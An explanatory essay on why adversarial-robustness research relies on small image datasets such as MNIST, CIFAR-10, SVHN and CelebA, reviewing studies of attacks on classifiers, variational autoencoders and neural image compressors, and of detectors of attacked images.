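# Why robustness research uses small image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and what the choice costs

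## The datasets and the reasons given for using them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which developers train on many labelled examples. A small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label even though a person still sees the original content. Robustness research studies these changes and the defences against them. Much of it uses toy image datasets, which are small, standard, freely available sets of labelled images that researchers use to test ideas, whether or not the task itself is useful.

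### Six datasets

MNIST, the oldest of the group, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces its history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected training digits from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and much harder test digits from 500 high school students. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed the two sets of digits so that training and test images would resemble each other, shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box, and centred it in a 28×28 frame. They made 60,000 test images but kept only 10,000, possibly because early 1990s computers handled the full set too slowly. The other 50,000 were missing until Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them.

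By 2017 the best classifiers had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, which left little room for improvement. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) offered a harder substitute, made up of 70,000 catalogue pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from the online retailer Zalando, sorted into ten categories. The files use the same format as MNIST, so a researcher need only change the download address. One support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

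SVHN (Street View House Numbers) also contains digits, but from photographs. For *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cropped more than 600,000 digits from Google Street View pictures and paid online workers to transcribe them. The digits vary in font, colour, lighting and sharpness. The paper reports 98.0% accuracy for humans and 90.6% for its best system.

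Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has ten non-overlapping classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 6,000 pictures in each. The full download is about 163 MB, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

Researchers who want harder data often use CelebA or ImageNet. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, assembled CelebA from about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, and a labelling company marked every face for 40 attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". ImageNet has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Most work uses the subset from ImageNet's annual competition, which has drawn entrants from more than fifty institutions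 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

| Dataset | Content | Images | Usual size in pixels | Values per image | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 70,000 | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes, bags | 70,000 | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| SVHN | house-number digits | about 630,000 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
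| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| CelebA | celebrity faces | about 200,000 | varies | varies | 40 attributes |
| ImageNet (competition subset) | objects and animals | about 1.2 million | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

The first four are toy datasets because they have tiny images, ten labels each, and tasks that few people studying attacks need done. SVHN fits this description least well. It has more images than CelebA, and Netzer and colleagues built it for a practical purpose. Google had deployed their digit reader to improve its maps. SVHN became a toy dataset later, when researchers who had no interest in reading house numbers used it.

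### What an attack is, and how researchers score it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the original content. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, write the definition out. Let F be the classifier, x the original image and l its correct label, so that F(x) = l. The attacker adds noise η to get x′ = x + η. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

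- F(x′) ≠ l, or, in a targeted attack, F(x′) equals a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance;
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the altered image lies within a fixed distance of the original.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, stands in for the requirement that a person should still recognise the picture, which no formula captures directly. Researchers in this field most often measure the distance between the original and altered pictures with L∞, the largest change to any single pixel.

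Pixel values in an MNIST digit run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 0.1 therefore lets an attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range, or 25 whole steps on the original scale. A grey pixel at 100 can end anywhere from 75 to 125, and a black background pixel can rise as far as 25. The attacker can change all 784 pixels at once within this limit.

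Many attacks choose how to change each pixel using the network's gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and may instead train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the same images work on the target.

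Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after each has been attacked within the budget. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. In *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (Goel, 2020), a small network trained to 98% accuracy on MNIST scored 23% against FGSM at ε = 0.1 and 20% against PGD. As the last two figures show, the result depends on the attack used, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

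Adversarial training is the most direct defense against attacks. The developer attacks the training images and trains the model on the altered versions, with their correct labels. Goel made one altered copy of each of the 60,000 training digits and trained on all 120,000 images. Accuracy on attacked test images rose from 23% to 61%. When he doubled the perturbation budget to 0.2, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the undefended network.

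Some of the systems studied are generative models, which make new images or reconstruct given ones instead of assigning labels. An attack on such a model aims to spoil or redirect its output. Because the output has no single correct label to check, someone has to judge, by eye or with an automatic measure, whether the image shows what it is supposed to show.

### Why researchers choose small data

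The reason researchers give most readily is that small datasets save time and resources. Goel chose MNIST partly because networks trained on it are manageable on a personal computer, which made it easier to run many experiments quickly. Xiao and colleagues explain MNIST's popularity in the same way, and add that every machine learning library has ready-made functions for loading it. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), on robots that handle objects, uses MNIST to try out image reconstruction because researchers can test one network design after another without first acquiring a large dataset.

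Small images save a lot of computation in a security study, because the number of combinations of defence and attack to test grows quickly. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on two datasets against six strengths of attacker, each with six methods of altering an image. That makes 648 combinations, and for most of them the attacker first had to train a stand-in network suited to the defence. Many university groups would not have had the computing power to run the same study on images with 49 times as many pixels.

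Small datasets also allow comparison with earlier work. Mahmood and colleagues picked CIFAR-10 partly because the developers of seven of the nine defences had already configured them for it. Using one dataset and, wherever possible, one network architecture let them attribute differences in the scores to the defences themselves. They found that seven of the nine improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points over no defence. Each new paper on CIFAR-10 strengthens the case for using it by giving later papers more results to compare against, and the dataset now has a public leaderboard for robustness. Research outside security uses small datasets too. *SPreV* (2025) cites standardised evaluation and reproducibility as grounds for using Fashion-MNIST, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a quantum learning method on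 MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Results can be compared on large datasets as well. In the ImageNet competition, every team trained on the same 1.2 million images and was tested on the same hidden set. A small dataset also makes it practical for an outsider to rerun both sides of the comparison.

Yadav and Bottou explain how a shared test set lets researchers detect smaller differences between classifiers. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images has an uncertainty of about 0.2 points either way, so two classifiers would have to differ by about 0.4 points before their error bars separated. But if both are tested on the same images, only the images on which they disagree matter. If n₁₂ is the number of images that the first gets wrong and the second gets right, and n₂₁ is the reverse, the first is worse, with 95% confidence, when n₁₂ − n₂₁ is at least 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁). An n₁₂ of four and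 an n₂₁ of zero are enough, since 1.7 × √4 is 3.4. That is a difference of 0.04 points, a tenth of the difference needed to separate the error bars.

A third reason is that the base task is nearly solved. Goel points out that networks reach high accuracy on MNIST so easily that he could concentrate on the attacks instead of on building a good digit reader. His network misread about 2 digits in 100 before the attack and 77 in 100 after it, so the attack caused almost all the errors. If the network had already failed a third of the time, it would be harder to separate the errors caused by the attack from the network's ordinary mistakes.

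Mahmood and colleagues treat a dataset's easiness as a defect. They left out MNIST to avoid a trivial dataset on which all the defences might do well, and they valued CIFAR-10 for being hard. Both positions are reasonable, because an easy task helps to isolate the effect of an attack, while a harder one helps to tell a good defence from a mediocre one.

The remaining reason is that anyone can judge the images. An adversarial example counts as one only if a person still sees the original content, and any reader can check that for a digit in a printed figure. Goel mentions attacks on photographs of skin lesions that turn a benign diagnosis into a malignant one, which a reader would need a dermatologist to check. Robustness researchers tend to assume this advantage without arguing for it. Netzer and colleagues come close to stating it when they note that most house numbers come from printed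 signs and are therefore "artificial and designed to be easily read", though they were writing about recognition. Their data also show a limit, because they could identify only 82% of the digits 25 pixels tall or less that their best model had misread.

The ease of judging results on digits also has a drawback for generative models. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* warns that digits are so simple to reconstruct that a network's middle layers can often memorise them. A clean "7" at the output is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on anything more complicated.

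### Grosse's defence of toy problems

These are all reasons of convenience, and a critic could accept them and still doubt that the results mean much. The machine learning researcher Roger Grosse gave a more ambitious defence in *Which research results will generalize?* (2014). He concedes that progress on a benchmark, whether MNIST or ImageNet, matters only if it helps people design better systems for real applications, so he asks which kinds of result carry over from benchmarks to those applications.

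He thinks a finding that algorithm A works better than algorithm B probably does not carry over to other datasets. Datasets differ in size, in complexity, in how many of their labels are wrong and in what other information comes with the images, and each of these affects which algorithm works better. He cites Netflix, which held a public contest for a better recommendation algorithm and never used the winning entry. He thinks knowledge of trade-offs does carry over. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training, which reduces overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples too closely, but makes each training step noisier. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the data, but the trade-off itself seems to hold quite generally. An engineer with a new problem can ask how it differs from the old ones and adjust.

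Small datasets give researchers time to find out why one method behaves differently from another. To do this, they have to vary one factor at a time and hold the rest fixed, which takes many more runs than simply using the method. On the hardest benchmarks, each run takes days or weeks, the software is often someone else's, and researchers are under pressure to beat the latest published result. In his own work on detecting objects in photographs, Grosse and a colleague, Joseph Lim, replaced one component of a system with another that solved exactly the same mathematical problem, and performance dropped sharply. Lim needed a week to find the cause, a difference in the rule that told each component when to stop calculating. Grosse argues that if such a small detail matters that much, comparing two entirely different systems by different authors explains very little.

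Grosse's argument is persuasive about how hard it is to explain results on large datasets. His claim that trade-offs generalise rests on his own experience and a few examples, and he was writing about ordinary learning algorithms, not ones under attack. Evidence from Yadav and Bottou also suggests that he is too pessimistic about rankings. They ran classifiers on the 50,000 recovered MNIST digits, which no researcher could have tuned a method to. The error of one standard network rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty, and the classifiers ranked in broadly the same order as before. However, those digits came from the same source as the old ones, so the experiment did not test whether rankings hold when the application changes.

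Liu and colleagues tested a face detector on images from a different source, 3,876 pictures that ordinary people had taken with their phones. The detector had beaten its rivals on CelebA by 9 to 22 percentage points. It still beat them on the phone pictures, but the margin shrank to 7 points.

### The case for representative data

The argument against relying on small datasets is that security research should show whether the classifier in a car or a phone will withstand an attack, and an attacker can use any weakness that real images allow. Controlled experiments on a toy dataset can establish why a defence works there, but not that the same cause operates elsewhere. More runs on the same dataset will not help, because they all share any peculiarity of the dataset that makes the defence work.

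One of Goel's defences shows how this happens. It sets every pixel above a threshold of 76.5, or 30% of the brightness range, to white and every pixel below it to black. At ε = 0.1 this raised accuracy from 23% to 91%. MNIST consists almost entirely of bright strokes on a black ground, and an attack at that budget can lift a black pixel only to 25, so the defence resets it to 0. At ε = 0.3 the attack can lift a black pixel to the threshold itself, and accuracy fell to 5%, worse than guessing. The defence is unsuitable for photographs at any budget, because the shades between black and white carry the content, and Goel notes that it is not feasible on ImageNet for this reason. The experiment is controlled and has a clear causal explanation, as Grosse asks, but that explanation depends on a feature of MNIST. Other researchers had already found a subtler version of the problem in attack detectors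 that relied on the digits' black border pixels.

Netzer and colleagues had found something similar without any attacker. Systems for reading scanned documents commonly begin by converting the image to pure black and white. Features designed for such images reached only 63.3% on SVHN, because the conversion usually failed to separate a house number from its background. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to work well on applications like theirs. They also wrote that SVHN closely relates to the recognition task inside a deployed system, and they expected improvements on it to "directly transfer" to the complete system for reading street numbers.

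A large dataset does not necessarily provide this kind of match. CelebA has 200,000 pictures, but professional photographers took them, so they may be a poor guide to phone snapshots. A larger dataset is not always a harder test for a defence, either. One defence in the study by Mahmood and colleagues applies a random series of distortions to each picture before classifying it. Its inventors had tested it only on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced accuracy on unattacked images. Mahmood and colleagues attribute such losses to the small number of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture (1,024, against 50,176 for ImageNet), which limits how much a defence can distort a picture before damaging its content.

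Grosse's argument and this one conflict less than they appear to. He defends using small datasets to find an explanation, and the thresholding example is a reason to check that explanation on different data before relying on it. A paper goes wrong when it skips that check and presents a result about digits as a result about classifiers in general.

The disagreement involves two properties that are easy to confuse. Reproducibility means that other researchers can obtain the same result from the same data and procedure. Representativeness is the degree to which a result on one dataset holds for other data, especially data from real applications. Goel's 91% could be perfectly reproducible and still have no bearing on photographs. A test inside Google's mapping system would represent the application exactly, but nobody outside the company could repeat it. Even MNIST is reproducible only in a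 narrow sense. Everyone can download identical files, but when Yadav and Bottou followed the published recipe for making them, they got one zero too many and one eight too few.

For any result from a small dataset, we therefore have to ask separately whether others could repeat the experiment and judge its output for themselves, and whether the result carried over when someone tried the same thing on harder data.

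## Attacks on image-generating models, tested on digits, house numbers and faces

Early research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with classifiers. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and tested the attacks on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They don't explain why they chose these datasets, and they leave CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work. The comparison is still useful because it is easy to see that a 7 has turned into a 0, but much harder to say what a successful attack on a face would look like.

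### Models that compress and rebuild images

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a latent code z, which is a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Kos and colleagues used codes of 50 numbers for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They used 1,024 numbers for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA, whose faces they shrank to 64×64 pixels.

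Strictly speaking, the encoder outputs a range of likely codes for each image (a mean and a variance for every number), and the VAE draws one at random. Developers train both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

−D_KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)] + E_q[log p(x|z)]

The term E_q[log p(x|z)] is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z|x), is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a bell curve centered on zero. Subtracting this divergence keeps the codes from scattering, so similar codes decode to similar images. A VAE is a generative model because a code drawn at random from p(z) should decode to a plausible new image.

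A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator to the VAE, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs). The discriminator is a network that learns to distinguish real images from the decoder's. The decoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, not only to match the original pixel by pixel. Kos and colleagues attacked both VAEs and VAE-GANs but mostly report results for the VAE-GAN, because it rebuilt digits much more cleanly.

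They also had to explain why anyone would attack such a model. In their scenario, two people share a trained VAE and save bandwidth by sending each other only latent codes. The attacker has a copy of the model but can't touch the data in transit. He puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it, compresses it and sends the code, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The same attack could work on someone who stores compressed pictures and opens them later, or on a surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it.

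### Three ways to alter the image

All three of their attacks search for an altered image x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ·L(x, x*) + A(x*)

L is the distance between the original and the altered image. Kos and colleagues measure it with L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A falls as the attacker gets closer to the desired result. There is no fixed budget ε here. The number λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept in return for a better result. The attacks differ in A:

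- In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a classifier that reads latent codes, then alters the image until this classifier returns the target label.
- In the output attack, the attacker picks a target image and alters x until its rebuilt version matches the rebuilt target.
- In the latent attack, the attacker alters x until its latent code is close to the target's code, without looking at the rebuilt image at all. The target can also be the average code of many images from one class.

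The output attack is slow because the decoder has to run at every step. It took 734 seconds to produce 1,000 altered MNIST digits, compared with 236 seconds for the latent attack. The researchers also tried FGSM, the one-step method, on the output. On the first 100 test digits, it changed none of the VAE's reconstructions and only two of the VAE-GAN's.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

A rebuilt image has no label to check. It may be a clean 0, a smudge, something between a 0 and a 6, or a clear 5 when the attacker wanted a 4. An attacker who needs only one success can look through the results and pick the best, but comparing attacks over thousands of images requires an automatic way to judge them.

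Kos and colleagues used the classifier that reads latent codes, but with a detour. They rebuilt the attacked image, x̂* = f_dec(f_enc(x*)), then encoded the rebuilt image again and classified the new code, ŷ = f_class(f_enc(x̂*)). Classifying the attacked image directly would only have shown whether the attack fooled the classifier. Classifying the rebuilt image comes closer to measuring what the receiver sees. From the resulting labels they computed two success rates over N attacked images:

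- AS_ignore-target = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ], the share of images whose rebuilt version no longer has the original label yᵢ;
- AS_target = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y_t], the share whose rebuilt version has the label y_t that the attacker wanted.

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker tries to turn 100 sevens into zeros, and the classifier reads the rebuilt images as 60 zeros, 30 nines and 10 sevens. Then AS_ignore-target is 90% and AS_target is 60%.

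Neither rate measures what the altered image looks like before compression, so an attacker who painted a 0 over each 7 would score 100% on both. The distance term in the search makes this less likely, but a person has to look at the altered images to confirm that they still show a 7.

### What happened on each dataset

On MNIST, the classifier attack almost always fooled the classifier, but the rebuilt images usually didn't show the target digit. For eight of the ten target digits, the classifier gave every attacked image the target label, and the lowest share was 95%, for the target 0. AS_target averaged about 22% over all 90 pairs of source and target digit. When the target was 4, the automatic measure didn't find a single rebuilt 4, and most of the rebuilt images looked like 5s. The failure is easy to see in the printed grid of digits.

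The output and latent attacks did much better on MNIST, and about as well as each other. The table below gives AS_target for each attack, averaged over the 90 pairs.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 22% | no effective setting found | not run |
| Output | 76% | 3% | by eye: very close to the target face |
| Latent | 78% | 51% | by eye: mostly close to the target face |

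The MNIST figures for the output and latent attacks come from the version that aims at an average of many target images. For a single target image, the paper reports identical figures for both attacks in all 90 cells and attributes the match to their sharing the same target. Two different objectives would hardly agree to a hundredth of a percent, so one table is probably a copy of the other. Two further tables are both captioned as the output attack on a single MNIST image, but 100% of the 1s became 5s in one and fewer than 1% did in the other. The most likely reason is that the target images were different random choices. Using a standard dataset does not make a result reproducible if the result depends this much on a detail the paper does not specify.

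On SVHN the latent attack worked far better than the output attack. Kos and colleagues looked at 100 reconstructed images from each attack, all meant to turn out as a 0, and counted about 85 convincing zeros for the latent attack and about 5 for the output attack. A researcher who had tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the choice of attack hardly mattered.

The automatic measure was also less reliable on SVHN. By that measure, the latent attack turned other digits into 0s between 48% and 71% of the time, depending on the source digit, well below the 85 in 100 that the researchers counted by eye. AS_ignore-target seems to reflect the classifier's ordinary errors on rebuilt house numbers more than the effect of the output attack. For zeros, it stayed between 29% and 34% across all nine target digits, even though the attack almost never produced the target. This is much less of a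 problem on MNIST, where the same kind of classifier read 98% of unattacked digits correctly.

Some of the altered images also no longer clearly showed the original digit. In a printed sample of twelve SVHN attacks, eleven rebuilt images showed the target, 0. But two of the twelve altered images already looked like zeros before compression, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a 0, depending on whether the viewer looked at the light or the dark areas. Up to a third of the sample fails the condition that a person should still see the original content. Kos and colleagues report this, but they count such images like any others in their success rates. One fix would be to ask people what the altered images show, as other researchers later did with attacked photographs.

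The researchers computed no success rates on CelebA because faces have no natural classes to serve as target labels. They ignored the dataset's 40 attributes, which could have shown whether a rebuilt face wore glasses, for example, but not whether it was the right face. Instead, they printed the rebuilt faces next to the target and judged them by eye. Most of the latent attack's faces closely resembled the target, and the output attack produced even closer matches with a slightly smaller change to the original image.

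The two attacks tied on MNIST, the latent attack won easily on SVHN, and the output attack had a small advantage on CelebA. Grosse would have predicted these changes in ranking, since he doubted that comparisons between algorithms carry over from one dataset to another. But the researchers also used different settings of λ and different sizes of latent code, so the datasets alone may not explain the changes. The more basic finding, that an attacker can steer what a VAE-GAN rebuilds, held on all three datasets.

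### Measuring the attack without a success criterion

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, worked on the same problem at about the same time and abandoned a yes-or-no criterion for success. They explain that they chose MNIST because it allowed very fast experiments under controlled conditions, and SVHN because it added noise and variety while still letting them run many experiments. They attacked the latent code for 25 pairs of original and target images, with 100 settings of the trade-off for each pair. For every setting, they plotted the change to the input against the remaining distance between the rebuilt image and the target, and compared the plots by eye.

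The plots were close to straight lines until the attack stopped improving, so the attacker had to change the input roughly in proportion to how much closer the rebuilt image came to the target. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier barely altered the rebuilt image.

Tabacof and colleagues found the same linear relationship inside classifiers, where the raw score for each label also changed in proportion to the distortion. A classifier's last step converts these scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a moderate shift in the scores makes the probabilities jump. An attack on a classifier therefore has a sharp point at which it succeeds. An autoencoder (the general name for an encoder and decoder pair) has no such final step, and its output drifts gradually from one picture towards another, so researchers have to choose how much change counts as success.

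The other group had also tried attacking the output directly, but only blurred the rebuilt image. Kos and colleagues said this sounded like their own output attack, which they had found very successful. But their results on SVHN, with about 5 zeros in 100, are closer to the other group's.

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a numerical measure based on the plots. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) objected that the earlier plots allowed only a visual comparison, and that the success rates of Kos and colleagues require labelled data and check only the class of the rebuilt image. An attacker who wants to substitute one contract for another needs the rebuilt image to show that particular contract, not just any contract. Their measure is the area under the curve in these plots, with both axes rescaled. A horizontal value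 of 1 is the distance from the original image to the target, so a change that large is as big as replacing the original with the target. An area near 1 means that the model resisted the attack, and an area near 0 means that a tiny change was enough for the attack to succeed. Because the measure needs no labels, it works on faces as well as on digits.

They applied it to several autoencoders on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, using 20 image pairs from each dataset. Averaged over all models and attacks, and multiplied by 100, the areas were 47 for MNIST, 40 for CelebA and 31 for SVHN. They call CelebA the hardest dataset to attack, but by these averages MNIST is the hardest. CelebA has the larger area only for attacks on the latent code, at 49 to 47, and that difference is within the margin of error.

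They had expected street numbers to be harder to attack than clean digits, so the low resistance of SVHN surprised them. In 2016 two of them had seen the same pattern and called it unsurprising, because large and complex models generally seem easier to attack. Kos and colleagues had less success on SVHN than on MNIST, but they had also changed the SVHN images less, by about half as much per pixel value in the latent attack. Which dataset is easier to attack therefore depends on how much distortion researchers allow and how they measure success.

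Which attack worked better also depended on the model. One of the autoencoders, DRAW, builds a picture in steps, attending to one part at a time. In its strongest form it scored 95 against latent attacks but only 47 against output attacks, while the simplest VAE scored 25 and 27. Testing with only the latent attack would have made DRAW look almost immune.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues chose the area over other candidate measures because it agreed best with their own impression of the images, so they still relied on visual judgment in the end. They were less impressed by the attacks than Kos and colleagues had been. No attack in their study produced a good likeness of the target without visibly distorting the input.

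### Why a single score can mislead

This difficulty predates the attacks, and researchers have long disagreed about how to score generative models. One common measure is the average log-likelihood, which reflects how much probability the model assigns to real images that it did not see during training. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model with a high likelihood can still produce poor pictures.

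Take a good model p and a useless one, q, that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time. Nearly all its pictures are noise. Its log-likelihood, however, is

log[0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)] ≥ log[0.01·p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The loss is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of likelihood when the logarithm is natural). On CIFAR-10, scores for different models can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice. The reverse case is just as simple. A model that stores the training images and returns them with invisible noise produces perfect pictures, but it gives almost no probability to new images. (Returning training images is also a privacy problem, since an attacker may recover them.)

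When researchers cannot compute a model's likelihood, they sometimes estimate it by drawing samples, placing a small bell curve around each one, and checking how much probability falls on the test images. Theis and colleagues tested this measure on MNIST by grouping the training digits into 10,000 clusters and treating the cluster averages as a model's samples. The averages scored 313 nats, while real training digits scored 243 and a GAN scored 225. Since averaged digits scored higher than real ones, the measure can't be a guide to quality, and Theis and colleagues advise against using it in most cases.

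They also show why L2 pixel distance, which the attack studies all rely on, is a poor measure of how similar two images look. They cropped CIFAR-10 pictures and then moved the crop by a few pixels, which hardly changed how the pictures looked. Yet after a shift of only two pixels, the closest training image by L2 could already be a different picture. An attack can therefore make a large L2 change that nobody would notice, or a small one that turns a 7 into a 0.

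Later automatic scores use a neural network to compare images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) feeds real and generated images through a classifier called Inception, trained on ImageNet, and records the activity in one of its last layers. It then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. The older Inception Score uses the same classifier and is high when each image gets a confident label and the set covers many labels. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) concludes that this score gives no useful guidance when comparing models. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) points out that a model can fail by making bad pictures or by making good pictures of only a few kinds, and that a single score such as FID can't separate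 the two. A more basic problem for attacks on VAEs is that FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether an attack made the model reconstruct a particular image as a different one.

Theis and colleagues recommend judging a model by the task it is meant for, and they accept judgement by eye when the task is to make pictures. This favours toy data for attacks on image-generating models, because anyone can judge the results.

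### How researchers judge these attacks now

The compression scenario has since become realistic. JPEG AI, the first standard for image compression with neural networks, now exists, and researchers attack neural compressors directly. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, built a public toolkit with ten families of these compressors. In the March 2026 version, they use no digits and test on street scenes, ImageNet and other photographs, including a set of 24 Kodak pictures that compression researchers have shared for decades.

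Their scores compare images automatically. Some measure differences between pixels. Another, MS-SSIM, compares visual structure at several scales, and VMAF is a learned score that its developers designed to match human ratings of video. The main robustness measure, for a compressor C and a similarity score FR, is

Δ = FR(x, x′) − FR(C(x), C(x′))

Suppose the original image x and the attacked image x′ have a similarity of 0.98, but their rebuilt versions have a similarity of only 0.70. Δ is then 0.28, which means the compressor has amplified a small change. Unlike the success rates of 2017, Δ takes the attacked input into account, so an attacker can't raise it just by painting over the picture.

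Bychkov and colleagues tested attacks on image compressors. Most of these attacks aim to spoil the rebuilt image rather than replace it with a chosen one, so there is no need to judge what the rebuilt image shows. The most damaging attacks push it as far as possible from the original. Compressors built on VAEs, GANs and diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise in steps) were among the most vulnerable. Bychkov and colleagues suspect that a latent code describing the whole image lets a small change spread everywhere. Larger models were also more vulnerable in general, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of the latent code, although a VAE-based compressor did worse than a conventional neural one of similar size. The pattern was nearly the same on every dataset, but all the datasets contain photographs, so we can't tell whether it would hold on MNIST.

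Broader work on autoencoders still relies on pixel distance. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) scores each attack by the L2 change in the output over 2,000 samples and calls this standard practice. This score is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show what the output turned into.

Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, return to the original scenario. Their attacker alters one picture until it compresses to exactly the same bits as a different picture. The receiver must then get the other picture, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked. At the strongest compression settings, the attack succeeded every time against two of three neural compressors on CelebA, ImageNet and Kodak pictures. It never succeeded against ordinary JPEG. At a weaker compression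 setting, it succeeded 32% of the time on CelebA and more than 90% of the time on the other two datasets.

This criterion covers only the model's output. Madden and colleagues also had to show that the altered picture still looked like the one it started from, which they measured with L2 distance and MS-SSIM. On MS-SSIM, where 1 means identical, the altered pictures averaged between 0.71 and 0.75 against their starting pictures and below 0.2 against the target. Those averages include failed attempts. They support the claim that the altered picture looks different from the target, but a similarity of 0.7 to the starting picture leaves room for visible noise, so the researchers print sample images for readers to check. These comparisons don't apply directly to a generator that draws a picture from a written prompt, because there is no original image to compare it with.

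## Detectors of attacked images that worked on digits but not on photographs

Detectors of attacked images are easier to score than attacks on image-generating models, where researchers have to decide what the resulting picture shows. A detector marks each image as clean or attacked, and the researcher already knows which it is. This removes one reason for preferring digits and makes it simple to run the same test on photographs and compare the results.

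Interest in detection grew because, by 2017, no defence could make a network classify attacked images correctly, but a system might at least be able to reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their classifiers were 99.4% accurate on clean MNIST digits and 91.5% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

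### Ten detectors on two datasets

The inventors of these detectors had mostly tested them against weak attacks such as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack of their own, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew about them. On MNIST, evading two of them required changes that people could notice or nearly notice, but attacked CIFAR-10 pictures still looked like the originals. The results below are for an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is in place.

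A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked images it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, 100 of them attacked. A detector with a 70% detection rate and a 40% false-alarm rate catches 70 attacked images and wrongly flags 3,960 clean ones. Flagging 40% of all images at random would flag about as many clean images and catch about 40 attacked ones.

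| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra label, "attacked" | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms |
| Separate network trained on clean and attacked images | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms |
| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers | no result | 81% caught, 28% false alarms |
| Principal components of the image | attacks detected | no detectable difference |
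| Principal components of the inner layers (first stage) | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms |
| Statistical comparison of two batches of images | no detection with 100 images | no detection with 10,000 images |
| Density of similar training images | attacks detected | attacked image scored as more typical 80% of the time |
| Disagreement under dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught |

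The table omits two of the ten detectors because Carlini and Wagner give no CIFAR-10 result of this kind for them. They also give no false-alarm rates for several of the best figures, including the 98.5%, although they advise other researchers to report these rates.

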